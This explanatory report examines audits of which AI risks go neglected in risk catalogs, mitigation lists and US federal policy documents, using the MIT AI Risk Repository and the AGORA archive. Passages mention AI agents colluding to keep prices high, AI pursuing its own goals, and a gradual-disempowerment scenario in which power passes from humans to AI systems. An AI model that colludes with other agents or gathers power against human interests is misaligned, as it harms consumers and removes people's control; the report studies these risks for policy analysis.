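# AI risks that institutional coverage audits repeatedly find neglected

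## What a coverage audit measures and which risks are in question

A coverage audit, or gap analysis, compares a list of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) with a body of documents or activities and reports which risks get little or no attention. Since 2024, such audits have repeatedly named some of the same risks as neglected. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Risk Initiative found AI welfare and multi-agent risks neglected in laws, and *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) found the same two neglected in research on AI risk. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the concentration of power is neglected in both laws and the public documents of large companies. Neil Thompson of MIT, whose group made the list that most recent audits use, explained the purpose in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the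 biggest AI risks*. If everyone attends to one risk and overlooks others that matter as much, he said, "that's something we should notice and address."

Whether a low count amounts to neglect is a harder question, and the answer depends partly on how the auditors arrived at the count.

### Four steps from a document to a gap

To illustrate the procedure, suppose an insurer's annual report makes four remarks about AI. First, its pricing model might charge some ethnic groups more for the same cover, so an outside firm tests the model every quarter and the insurer withdraws any version that fails. Second, criminals have begun to file false claims using cloned voices. Third, rivals are adopting AI quickly, and the insurer could lose customers to them. Fourth, its claims software negotiates repair prices with the garages' own AI agents (programs that pursue a goal with little supervision), and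 they sometimes agree on prices that nobody on either side can explain.

Auditors first choose a list of risks, and they can identify gaps only for risks on that list. If the list has no entry for AI systems dealing with one another, they record a remark about such systems haggling under a related heading, such as lack of transparency, or leave it out.

Next they choose the documents. In this example, they might choose the annual reports of ten insurers, which would exclude anything in the companies' internal risk registers. Saeri and colleagues read the annual reports of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, along with other public documents about AI. They concede that disclosure is an imperfect guide to conduct, because a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose a risk and do little about it.

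The next step is coding, in which someone decides whether each document covers each risk on the list. Saeri and colleagues counted any public statement in which a company recognizes that a risk exists or is relevant, even if the company describes no response. Under that rule, the insurer's document covers discrimination, fraud and, if the list includes them, multi-agent risks. The remark about rivals is harder to code. It concerns competition over AI, but the MIT list's entry for competitive dynamics concerns races that lead developers to release unsafe systems, and the insurer worries only about its market share. A careful coder would not count the remark, but a hasty one might, and over hundreds of documents such decisions affect the totals.

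Language models now do much of this work. Researchers from MIT and from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) piloted the approach on more than 950 laws, policies and similar documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes an earlier test in which they compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the resulting patterns "indicative" and says they need further checking.

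Last, the auditors count the documents that cover each risk, rank the risks by that count, and treat the lowest-ranked ones as gaps. Some risk always has to rank last, so a low rank alone doesn't show how much attention a risk deserves. Slattery and colleagues note that their collection doesn't capture how likely or severe its risks are. To call a gap serious, an auditor needs another measure, such as expert ratings.

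### Breadth and depth

"Coverage" can mean two things. Breadth is the share of documents that mention a risk at all. Depth is the share of those mentioning documents that treat the risk in detail. Take the ten insurers again, with invented numbers:

| Risk | Reports that mention it | Reports that treat it in detail | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 8 | 1 | 80% | 12.5% |
| Discrimination | 2 | 2 | 20% | 100% |

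Nearly every insurer mentions fraud, but almost none says what it does about it, so fraud has high breadth and low depth. Multiplying breadth by depth gives the share of all reports that treat a risk in detail, which is 10% for fraud (one insurer) and 20% for discrimination (two insurers). Fraud is therefore the more neglected risk by this measure, although discrimination looks more neglected by breadth alone.

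Depth is unstable when few reports mention a risk. If only two do, changing one verdict can move depth from 100% to 50%, and if none do, depth is undefined.

Some audits use a graded scale instead of a yes or no. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored policy documents from 0 to 3. A 0 means the document does not address the risk, a 1 that it mentions the risk, a 2 that it includes some provisions against the risk, and a 3 that it adds a way to enforce them. This scale captures depth, but averaging the scores mixes depth with breadth again. If every detailed treatment in the table earned a 3 and every bare mention a 1, fraud would average 1.0 across the ten reports and discrimination 0.6, so fraud would again rank first because of its seven bare mentions.

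### The MIT risk list

Most recent audits take their risks from the AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues at MIT and partner institutions first released in August 2024. The repository classifies risks by type into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and this report calls that classification the MIT risk list.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
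| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Power centralization; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
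| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

The team compiled the list by searching for published classifications of AI risk and copying out each risk in its original wording. They then tried to sort the risks into an existing scheme, a 2022 classification of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. When risks did not fit, they changed the scheme and sorted again. The 2022 scheme had no category for competitive dynamics, pollution of the information ecosystem, AI welfare or multi-agent risks, so the team added all four.

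A single reviewer coded each risk and assigned it only to the most relevant subdomain, even when it fit several. For example, a passage about AI-written propaganda that leaves citizens unable to agree on basic facts could fit under disinformation or information-ecosystem pollution, but it counts toward only one, so the other appears slightly less covered.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has also grown. Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) still describes 43 source classifications and 23 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists 13 classifications added in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine more in December 2025, which brings the total to 74. The law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* records that the April 2025 version added a twenty-fourth subdomain, multi-agent risks. An audit that used an earlier version could not have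 reported multi-agent risks as a gap, however little its documents covered them.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since applied the same classification to incident reports and governance documents. This makes the two datasets easy to compare, but a quirk in the classification can affect both. Franklin's audit is one of the exceptions, as it uses a list of 29 risks instead.

### The risks in question

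Six of the seven risks at issue have their own line on the MIT list.

AI welfare concerns how to treat AI systems that might be sentient, including any rights they might have. If a model could feel something like pain, a developer that ran a million copies of it through distressing test conversations would cause harm on a large scale, quite possibly without knowing it. Slattery and colleagues placed AI welfare under "AI system safety", reasoning that safety can include protecting AI from people as well as people from AI.

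Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, even if each system is safe by itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, published in early 2025, distinguishes three ways for things to go wrong: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals come into conflict, or agents cooperate when they shouldn't, for instance to keep market prices high. Slattery and colleagues give an example of failed coordination. Driving models trained on American conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles and models trained on Indian ones shared the goal of clearing the road, but they blocked traffic in 77.5% of the scenarios.

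Competitive dynamics is the risk that developers or states racing for advantage release unsafe AI. For example, a company might cut its safety tests from eight weeks to two after learning a rival's launch date, or a country might authorize AI to launch cyberattacks because it expects its enemies to do the same. Ordinary business competition doesn't count, as the insurer's report showed.

Power centralization means that AI concentrates power and resources in those who own or control the advanced systems. For example, if a country's hospitals, tax offices and welfare agencies all depended on one firm's model, the firm could dictate terms to the government. The subdomain's full name adds "unfair distribution of benefits," so it also includes documents that aren't about concentrated power, such as one about villages without the internet access to use a chatbot.

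Information-ecosystem pollution occurs when AI-generated content erodes people's shared picture of reality. Some studies call it "loss of consensus reality." For example, two neighbors might each get their news from an assistant that has learned what they like to hear, and after a year be unable to agree on whether there was an epidemic. This can happen without anyone lying, unlike disinformation, which belongs to another domain.

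Devaluation of human effort occurs when AI reproduces human creative and economic work in ways that destabilize the systems that rely on that work. For example, an illustrator loses commissions to an image generator that learned her style from her pictures, and fewer young people then learn to draw. Saeri and colleagues call this "devaluation of human creativity." General job losses are listed separately, under inequality and employment.

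### Gradual disempowerment, a risk without a line

The seventh risk is the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces the human participation they depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI system trying to seize power.

The argument starts from the observation that today's large institutions serve human wants fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking, and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people as workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. If AI becomes the more competitive option in almost every role, institutions need people less. Firms that insist on human oversight lose ground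 to firms that don't, and people who no longer earn wages have less power to strike and less money to spend. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits instead of its citizens' labor has little incentive to represent those citizens.

The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion, which helps them replace more people and profit further. In the milder outcome, humans stay rich but decide less and less. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues think this could be an existential catastrophe and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

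The argument depends heavily on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If AI stalled well short of replacing most workers, institutions would still need people, and the argument would be much weaker.

The subdomains on the MIT risk list closest to gradual disempowerment are loss of human agency and power centralization. The way Slattery and colleagues, who made the list, classified one framework favors loss of human agency. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks, including a "gradual loss of control" modeled on a gradual disempowerment scenario. Slattery and colleagues filed this framework under five subdomains. Four of them match Chin's other risks (weapons and cyberattacks, geopolitical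 rivalry, environmental damage, sudden loss of control), which leaves loss of human agency for gradual loss of control.

Neither subdomain fits gradual disempowerment well. Loss of human agency includes people who let an AI decide what they eat or whom they date, so a document full of such cases would count as covering it even if the document never mentioned states or economies. Power centralization usually means that a few humans hold power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also include power passing entirely from humans to AI systems. An audit based on the MIT list can therefore identify gaps in these two subdomains, but not in coverage of gradual disempowerment itself.

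### Two readings of the same results

The repeated findings have two possible explanations. Legislators, companies and researchers may in fact be neglecting these risks. Or the audits may make the risks look neglected because they share so much, including the MIT list and several of the people who made it. That list may define a risk narrowly, may have added it late, or may place passages about it in a neighboring subdomain.

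Comparing audits that differ in their documents, risk lists and authors can distinguish these explanations. If a gap persists when the list changes, the list is unlikely to be the cause. A gap that appears with only one list, or in only one kind of document, needs an explanation specific to that list or kind of document. The explanation may well differ from one risk to the next.

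## What risk catalogs leave out

The AI Risk Repository started as an audit of risk catalogs, meaning published lists or classifications of AI risks. Slattery and colleagues had to check what each catalog contained before combining them, which also showed them what each one lacked. For the 2024 version, they coded 43 catalogs against the 23 risk subdomains the repository then had. The average catalog mentioned 34% of the subdomains. The fullest, a study of the ethics of AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues, mentioned 70%. Discrimination appeared in 63% of the catalogs, information-ecosystem pollution and competitive dynamics in 12% each, and AI welfare in one catalog (2%).

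Nearly a quarter of the catalogs covered less than a fifth of the subdomains. In the announcement by MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), Slattery worried that decision-makers who consult incomplete overviews could "develop collective blind spots."

A risk may be missing from a catalog because the people who wrote it didn't think of the risk, thought it too speculative to list, or were writing for a purpose to which it didn't matter. The omission doesn't tell us whether anyone acts on the risk. A hospital can test its diagnostic software for bias every month without having read a catalog. Inclusion doesn't tell us either, since a risk can appear in every catalog while nobody works on it.

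### How the team found and coded the catalogs

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for texts that combined words for AI, for risk or harm, and for a framework, taxonomy or review. The search and later inquiries produced more than 17,000 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that chose which records to show next based on their earlier decisions, so they could stop without screening every record. Their main criterion for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row.

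As a check, they had named four key papers that the software should find. It found three, and the fourth was still several thousand places down the queue. They switched to a different model, and the missing paper appeared within the first two records. They also checked the reference lists of the catalogs they had found, looked up later papers that cited those catalogs, and asked the catalogs' authors what was missing.

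The texts the team excluded probably matter more for the gaps than the texts its search missed. The team left out texts not in English and texts about one industry or place. After registering its research plan, it also decided to leave out texts about a single category of risk and texts about the sources of risk. The single-category rule excludes any paper wholly about AI welfare, however thorough. It also excludes papers wholly about discrimination, so it can't by itself explain why welfare ranks so far below discrimination. But it does mean that the 2% figure describes general-purpose catalogs, not everything written about AI welfare.

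The rule about sources of risk may have a larger effect on coverage of competitive dynamics. A race between developers is more a cause of accidents than a kind of accident, and the search is more likely to miss writing about causes.

The current version of the repository, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026, contains 1,725 risks from 74 catalogs. The team coded 1,506 of them, or 87%, against the MIT list, which by then had 24 subdomains. They say they have not formally tested whether people outside the team would sort the risks the same way.

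### Which gaps narrowed between 2024 and 2026

The table gives the share of catalogs that mention each risk. It uses loss of human agency as a proxy for gradual disempowerment, which is not a separate entry on the MIT list, and includes discrimination for comparison.

| Risk | 2024 version (43 catalogs) | 2026 version (74 catalogs) |
|---|---|---|
| AI welfare | 2% | 3% |
| Multi-agent risks | no such category | 7% |
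| Information-ecosystem pollution | 12% | 16% |
| Competitive dynamics | 12% | 21% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 32% |
| Loss of human agency | 27% | 34% |
| Power centralization | 37% | 41% |
| Discrimination | 63% | 63% |

Coverage of competitive dynamics rose the most, by nine percentage points. Coverage of devaluation of human effort didn't change, and only one more catalog now covers AI welfare. The average catalog still covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. The fullest is now a 2024 catalog by Gipiškis and colleagues, which covers 20. The four it lacks include information-ecosystem pollution, devaluation of human effort and AI welfare.

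Given these percentages, if a company reads three randomly chosen catalogs before writing its own list of risks, there is about a 95% chance that at least one mentions discrimination. The chance is about 50% for competitive dynamics and about 8% for AI welfare.

Some authors have probably become more attentive, but the gaps may also have narrowed because the later catalogs were collected differently. The team ran its database search only once, in 2024. The 31 catalogs added since came from recommendations by experts, authors and website visitors, and experts who follow the repository may well favor catalogs that fill its known gaps. About three in ten of the added catalogs mention competitive dynamics, compared with five of the original 43. Yet two of those additions date from 2022 and 2023, before the search, so part of the apparent progress comes from adding older work.

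The 7% figure for multi-agent risks needs even more care. Five catalogs cover these risks, and the team added all five in April 2025 or later, when the subdomain already existed or was being introduced. The two rounds of additions in that period brought in 18 catalogs, so the share among them is 28%. Among the 56 earlier catalogs it is zero. Perhaps none of the 56 addresses interactions between AI systems. But if the coders did not recheck them after adding the category, the 7% partly reflects how new the category is. One of the December 2025 additions that the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes lists multi-agent safety failures among the risks of language-model agents, so the topic is at least appearing in new catalogs.

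Counting risks instead of catalogs changes the order. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of all coded risks, more than devaluation of human effort (2%) or competitive dynamics (1%). Only five catalogs mention multi-agent risks, but they can go into detail. One, by Hammond and colleagues, covers nothing else. (Its inclusion suggests that the team did not strictly apply the rule against single-risk texts.) By contrast, a third of catalogs mention devaluation of human effort, but few divide it any further. AI welfare is rare by both measures. Its share of coded risks is below 1%, and the paper's breakdowns of the subdomain are all in thirds, so it may contain as few as three entries.

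The number of entries is only a rough measure of how much attention a risk gets. As *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out, the repository keeps equivalent concepts from different catalogs as separate entries, so an author who splits one concern into six risks adds six entries.

The 74 catalogs are also not all independent, since three are taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023. All three cover power centralization and devaluation of human effort, and none covers competitive dynamics or AI welfare. If the team had counted them as one, the first two risks would look slightly less widely covered.

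The 2022 taxonomy was also the starting point for the MIT list. Its risks fall under only 13 of the list's current 24 subdomains, and the other 11 include four of the five least-mentioned: AI welfare, multi-agent risks, information-ecosystem pollution and competitive dynamics. (The fifth is unequal performance across groups, at 16%.) But the 11 also include lack of robustness, which 56% of catalogs mention, and AI pursuing its own goals, at 49%, so absence from the 2022 taxonomy doesn't by itself explain why a subdomain is rarely mentioned. One explanation for the four is that Weidinger and colleagues overlooked the same risks as most of their field. Another is that coders file many of the relevant passages under a neighboring subdomain, such as disinformation. Both are plausible for information-ecosystem pollution. The second is hard to believe for AI welfare, since a passage about the suffering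 of machines wouldn't fit under any other subdomain.

### The same risks in the academic literature

General risk catalogs also have to cover problems such as toxic chatbots and leaked medical records, so papers that deal only with society-wide harm might be expected to list more of the seven risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed papers of that kind. It uses "systemic risk," a term from the European Union's AI Act, to mean large-scale threats to whole societies or economies. The team searched three academic databases for phrases such as "existential risk" and "societal harm" and got 1,781 results. Three reviewers screened these independently, leaving 86 documents. From a quick reading of those, the team drew up 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk, meaning things that cause or contribute to the harm.

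| Risk | Nearest category of risk | Nearest sources of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | Power | Winner-take-all dynamics |
| Information-ecosystem pollution | Information | Difficulty of telling synthetic content from authentic |
| AI welfare | Harms to non-humans | None |
| Competitive dynamics | Security, which includes arms races | Dangerous development races; geopolitical competition |
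| Multi-agent risks | None | Interconnected networks; interactions between AI components |
| Devaluation of human effort | Economy, loosely | Ability to automate jobs, loosely |
| Gradual disempowerment | Irreversible change, in part | Substitution of humans; limited human oversight |

Academics who write about large-scale harm have raised most of the seven risks, but they list racing developers and interacting systems mainly as sources of risk. This supports the suspicion that competitive dynamics seems thinly covered in catalogs partly because many authors regard it as a cause. Only devaluation of human effort has no close match. The review treats automation as a matter of jobs and wages, which the MIT list counts separately.

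Uuk and colleagues list the categories alphabetically without counting the papers for each, and one paper out of 86 could have been enough to put a category on the list. AI welfare shares its category with large-scale harm to animals. The review shows that these ideas appear in the academic literature, but not how common they are there.

The Uuk taxonomy isn't a fully separate check on the repository either, since Slattery co-wrote the taxonomy and Uuk co-wrote the repository. The repository credits only two of its 74 catalogs with covering AI welfare. One is a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues, and the other is listed as Uuk (2025), which appears to be a later edition of this taxonomy. If so, the two catalogs aren't fully independent, because Meek's review was among the 86 documents that Uuk and colleagues read.

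### What reviews of ethics guidelines found missing

Before risk catalogs became common, companies, governments and professional bodies published guidelines for ethical AI, and researchers audited those too. These audits are useful here because they predate the MIT list and can't have inherited its categories. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) identified 11 principles across 84 guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 guidelines and fairness in 68, but sustainability appeared in only 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

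Those low scores have only partly carried over to the risk catalogs. Environmental harm now appears in 38% of the repository's catalogs, and inequality and worse jobs, which are much of what the guidelines meant by solidarity, appear in 44%. The comparison is loose because the guidelines list principles rather than risks.

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 guidelines and looked for omissions. Two of the many he named resemble gaps in today's catalogs: machine consciousness, and the loss of social cohesion when AI ranks and filters what people see online. The first is a precondition for most concerns about AI welfare, and the second is close to information-ecosystem pollution. A third omission, dangerous artificial general intelligence, has become less common, as almost half of the catalogs in the repository now cover AI pursuing its own goals. Hagendorff thought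 guidelines could be excused for leaving out general intelligence because it was speculative. Catalog writers may excuse leaving out AI welfare for the same reason, though they soon began to include misaligned AI despite it.

### Which risks have proposed remedies

A catalog may list a risk without offering any remedy for it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* collects 2,206 proposed remedies, or mitigations, from 47 frameworks published between 2018 and 2026. The team screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for further documents. They then classified each mitigation by the risk it addresses, who should carry it out, and several other features, with help from language models whose work they checked against human reviewers. As with the catalogs, they excluded documents about a single risk.

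It can be hard to tell which risk a remedy addresses. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the collection, with 831 mitigations from 13 documents. Only seven of the documents explicitly link their measures to risks. One of these pairs a system for validating an AI's alignment with the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. Two more documents imply a link and four give none, so a coder has to infer which risk a measure is for. Many measures also address several risks. Whistleblower protection, for example, helps against a rushed release, a privacy breach and a biased model, and counting it for one risk instead of all of them can change which risk ranks last.

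The types of remedy give a better idea of where proposals are scarce. Saeri and colleagues sorted the 831 mitigations into 23 types. Several have an evident use against the risks at issue here:

- Assessments of societal impact look at power, employment and cultural values, which bear on power centralization and the devaluation of human effort.
- Labels on AI-generated content work against information-ecosystem pollution.
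- Rules that constrain when a developer may scale up or release a model, and protections against conflicts of interest, work against competitive dynamics.

None of the 23 descriptions mentions protecting AI systems from mistreatment or managing interactions between AI systems. This suggests that AI welfare and multi-agent risks have the fewest mitigations designed for them. The evidence is stronger for welfare. General measures can address some multi-agent risks. Monitoring after release, for example, can catch two pricing agents that have begun to collude. In addition, 83 of the 831 mitigations come from Gipiškis and colleagues, whose catalog covers multi-agent risks. It is harder to think of a general safeguard that would also protect AI systems from mistreatment.

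All of these are proposals, and the MIT team cautions that the collection does not show which of them organizations use or how well they work. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) instead examines the measures that organizations took after real AI incidents, and it adds new categories because the 23 types did not cover all of those measures. Lists of proposals therefore miss some of what happens in practice, and they may include measures that nobody has tried. But incidents can correct the lists only for risks that produce incidents. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot leaves a record and usually prompts a response, while a slow shift of power toward the owners of AI systems may never produce an event that anyone would report.

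## What laws and policy documents leave out

Risk catalogs have no legal force, so to see which risks lawmakers take up, researchers at MIT and Georgetown University used AGORA, an archive of laws, bills, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. The archive belongs to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown's CSET. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that people who study AI rules lacked shared concepts for describing them. AGORA also includes company pledges and Chinese policy, but most of it is US federal material.

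### A language model reads the archive

CSET and MIT announced the pilot in October 2025. The team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents against the MIT list. The three risks with the least coverage were AI welfare, multi-agent risks and devaluation of human effort. In April 2026, CSET announced an update with more than 1,000 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the same three risks had the least coverage, followed by power centralization and environmental harm.

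According to Learn By Doing With Steven, a newsletter that summarizes the April update, the team replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one between the two analyses and reworded its instructions to make the model less overconfident. The bottom three stayed the same, so the old scale probably hadn't caused their low ranking. The model could still have missed the same passages both times.

The team chose that model after a trial on only six documents. The model classified only about 1% of the federal documents in the archive as mentioning multi-agent risks. Six documents drawn at random would have about an 8% chance of including at least one of those, so the trial probably provided little evidence of how well the model recognizes rare risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since begun a systematic validation study and meanwhile uses spot checks to find and correct misclassifications.

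An older page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, contains an error that anyone quoting the project could repeat. It lists the fifth of the least-covered risks as "3.2 (Environmental Harm)", but on the MIT list 3.2 is information-ecosystem pollution and environmental harm is 6.6. The number is almost certainly wrong, since the newer map has environmental harm in the same position, without a number. The two risks get similar coverage anyway, with 38 federal documents mentioning environmental harm and 41 mentioning information-ecosystem pollution.

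The older page also has a warning about its results for "governance failure", the risk that rules and oversight can't keep up with AI. This was among the most covered risks in the pilot and on both versions of the map, but the team cautions against relying on that result because the model doesn't interpret the category well enough. The model may be overcounting because most laws set up some kind of oversight, and it can misclassify a passage that creates an inspectorate as one about inspectorates failing. The newer page has only a general warning that the model tends to overestimate coverage where a document contains governance language.

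A model's tendency to over-detect risks makes the lowest rankings slightly more credible. If such a model still detects almost no coverage of AI welfare, the documents probably contain very little.

### What 684 federal documents mention

The maps give rankings, not counts. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for counts. It reuses the model's classifications for 684 documents that were proposed by US federal authorities and last active between January 2020 and January 20, 2026.

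Each document gets a score from 1 to 3 for each risk. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A 3, which Hung and colleagues call "good coverage," requires comprehensive measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. A bill with one concrete requirement in one sentence fits neither a 2 nor a 3, so the model had to round it up or down. The document must also address the risk itself, so describing a regulator's duties doesn't count as covering governance failure unless the text explains how the regulator might fail.

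(The paper's appendix prints the definitions of fraud and of cyberattacks under each other's names. If the model worked from the swapped text, those two counts are unreliable, but neither risk is at issue here.)

The table shows the results for the seven risks and, for comparison, discrimination. Loss of human agency again stands in for gradual disempowerment.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
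|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare | 0 | 0% | 0 | undefined |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Information-ecosystem pollution | 41 | 6.0% | 12 | 29.3% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |

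The first four risks together have 46 mentions and two detailed treatments in six years of federal documents. With numbers this small, the depth percentages mean little. But the counts are so low that these risks would still look neglected unless the model missed most of the relevant passages. Some of the 21 mentions of power centralization may be only about unfair distribution of benefits.

Few federal documents mention information-ecosystem pollution or loss of human agency, but those that do discuss them in about as much detail as they do other risks. These documents are brief about nearly every risk. Among the 23 risks mentioned at all, the median depth is 27.5%, and the highest, for toxic content, is 44.7%.

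Breadth is also low partly because AGORA includes narrow provisions that have little to do with most AI risks. It enters some laws section by section, and one such section, from a flood-forecasting act, sets up research fellowships at the National Weather Service, with AI as a possible topic. No one would expect that section to cover collusion between AI agents. Documents like this lower the breadth of every risk, so the differences between risks are more informative than the percentages. Hung and colleagues also didn't weight documents by importance, so the fellowship section counts as much as a major executive order.

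Not all of the documents are in force, either. CSET counted 147 AI-related laws Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, so bills that never passed may well make up much of the 684. The counts therefore measure what federal politicians and officials wrote about, including a good deal they never put into effect.

Hung and colleagues then asked whether this attention reaches the sectors that need it. For each pair of a risk and a sector, they calculated the share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector. They subtracted this share from an expert panel's rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, of how vulnerable the sector is to the risk. A second version accounts for depth by replacing the share *s* with √(*s* × *d*), where *d* is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the depth. Without the 0.1, a sector mentioned only briefly would score the same as one never mentioned. For example, a sector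 that appears in 20% of the documents on a risk, never in detail, scores √(0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.14.

Finance has the widest gap on breadth alone, and finance and health care have the widest when depth is also counted. Only 20% of the federal documents that mention fraud also mention finance. No documents mention AI welfare, so the share of them that mention each sector is undefined. Hung and colleagues treated this as no coverage, which raised every sector's score, and repeated the analysis without AI welfare as a check.

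### Racing as a danger, or losing the race

Competitive dynamics is the only one of the seven risks that federal documents mention more often than risk catalogs do (37% versus 21%), and only three risks on the MIT list get more federal mentions. But few of the federal mentions of competitive dynamics go into detail. Federal documents mention discrimination about a third as often but discuss it in detail almost as often.

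The wording of the category may explain this. It covers both the race for advantage and the unsafe releases that result. A document whose author thinks the danger lies in losing the race can fully match the first part without addressing the second.

Several prominent documents in ETO AGORA begin with the benefits of AI. President Trump's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* starts from the premise that American leadership in AI will promote security and "dominance across many domains." The *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* opens with AI's importance for growth, national security and global competitiveness.

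In an earlier order, the *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump revoked existing AI policies to strengthen American leadership, according to ETO AGORA's summary. He also told officials to review measures that resulted from President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and to suspend or revise any that conflicted with the new policy. Whether or not Biden's measures made anyone safer, a government that drops safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals is an example of competitive dynamics as the MIT list defines it, and hardly a warning about it. Biden's order also listed American leadership in AI among its goals, along with safety and privacy.

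Safety measures can also appear in documents that aim to speed up AI development. ETO AGORA's summary of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists removing regulations alongside supporting model evaluations, biosecurity and research into how models work. The summary does not describe haste as a source of danger.

Senators Chris Coons and Tom Cotton sponsored a resolution on preserving the American lead in AI, dated November 2025 according to congress.wiki (2025). It supports denying advanced chips to strategic rivals, above all China. WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance* quotes Coons as saying that the country's prosperity and safety rest on its ability to "win the AI race." On this view, going faster than China makes Americans safe, which is nearly the opposite of the worry behind the MIT category. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical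 of the large technology companies, argues that talk of a race has been used to resist calls for slower development and stronger regulation.

These documents are well known and aren't a random sample of the 251. Hung and colleagues report only the total, so we can't tell how many of the 251 warn about racing, or whether these documents are among them. Still, the low depth of coverage suggests that many don't. Detailed treatment requires measures against the risk, and someone who wants to win a race has no reason to propose measures against racing.

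The other is a mismatch with the MIT map. Federal documents mention competitive dynamics (251 times) far more often than privacy (184) or transparency (163). But on the map, which covers the whole archive, privacy and transparency are among the five most covered risks and competitive dynamics isn't. The rest of the archive, which includes state laws and company policies, must therefore mention competitive dynamics much less than the other two. That makes sense if most of the federal mentions concern rivalry with China, which is a matter for Congress and the White House. If they concerned rushed product launches, state legislatures would have just as much reason to discuss the subject.

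Coverage of competitive dynamics falls to 6% of federal documents if we count only the 41 that discuss the topic in detail, and some of those may be plans for winning the competition.

### Why the gaps might exist

Hung and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gaps but didn't test them. One is that lawmakers find it easier to write about a risk that resembles something they already regulate, such as privacy or computer security. They have no such template for AI agents that interact with one another, and it is still unclear who is accountable when those agents cause harm.

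Another is that the harm is often indirect or gradual, with nobody clearly responsible for it. An illustrator who loses work to image generators can't trace the loss to any one company's decision, and neither can a legislator who wants to help her. Socioeconomic risks also raise the question of who should gain and who should lose from AI, and the affected groups disagree about the answer.

The lack of a template explains breadth better than depth. As the explanation predicts, security is the most mentioned risk and privacy the fifth, but their depths are 22% and 26%, slightly below the median. Environmental harm is harder to explain this way, because regulators have had environmental law to copy from for decades, yet only 38 federal documents mention the environmental harm that AI causes, and two treat it in detail.

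Slow lawmaking may matter for the newest risks. Hung and colleagues found that some measures took up to 664 days to go from proposal to enactment, while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. Rules about interacting agents could easily arrive after the agents are in wide use.

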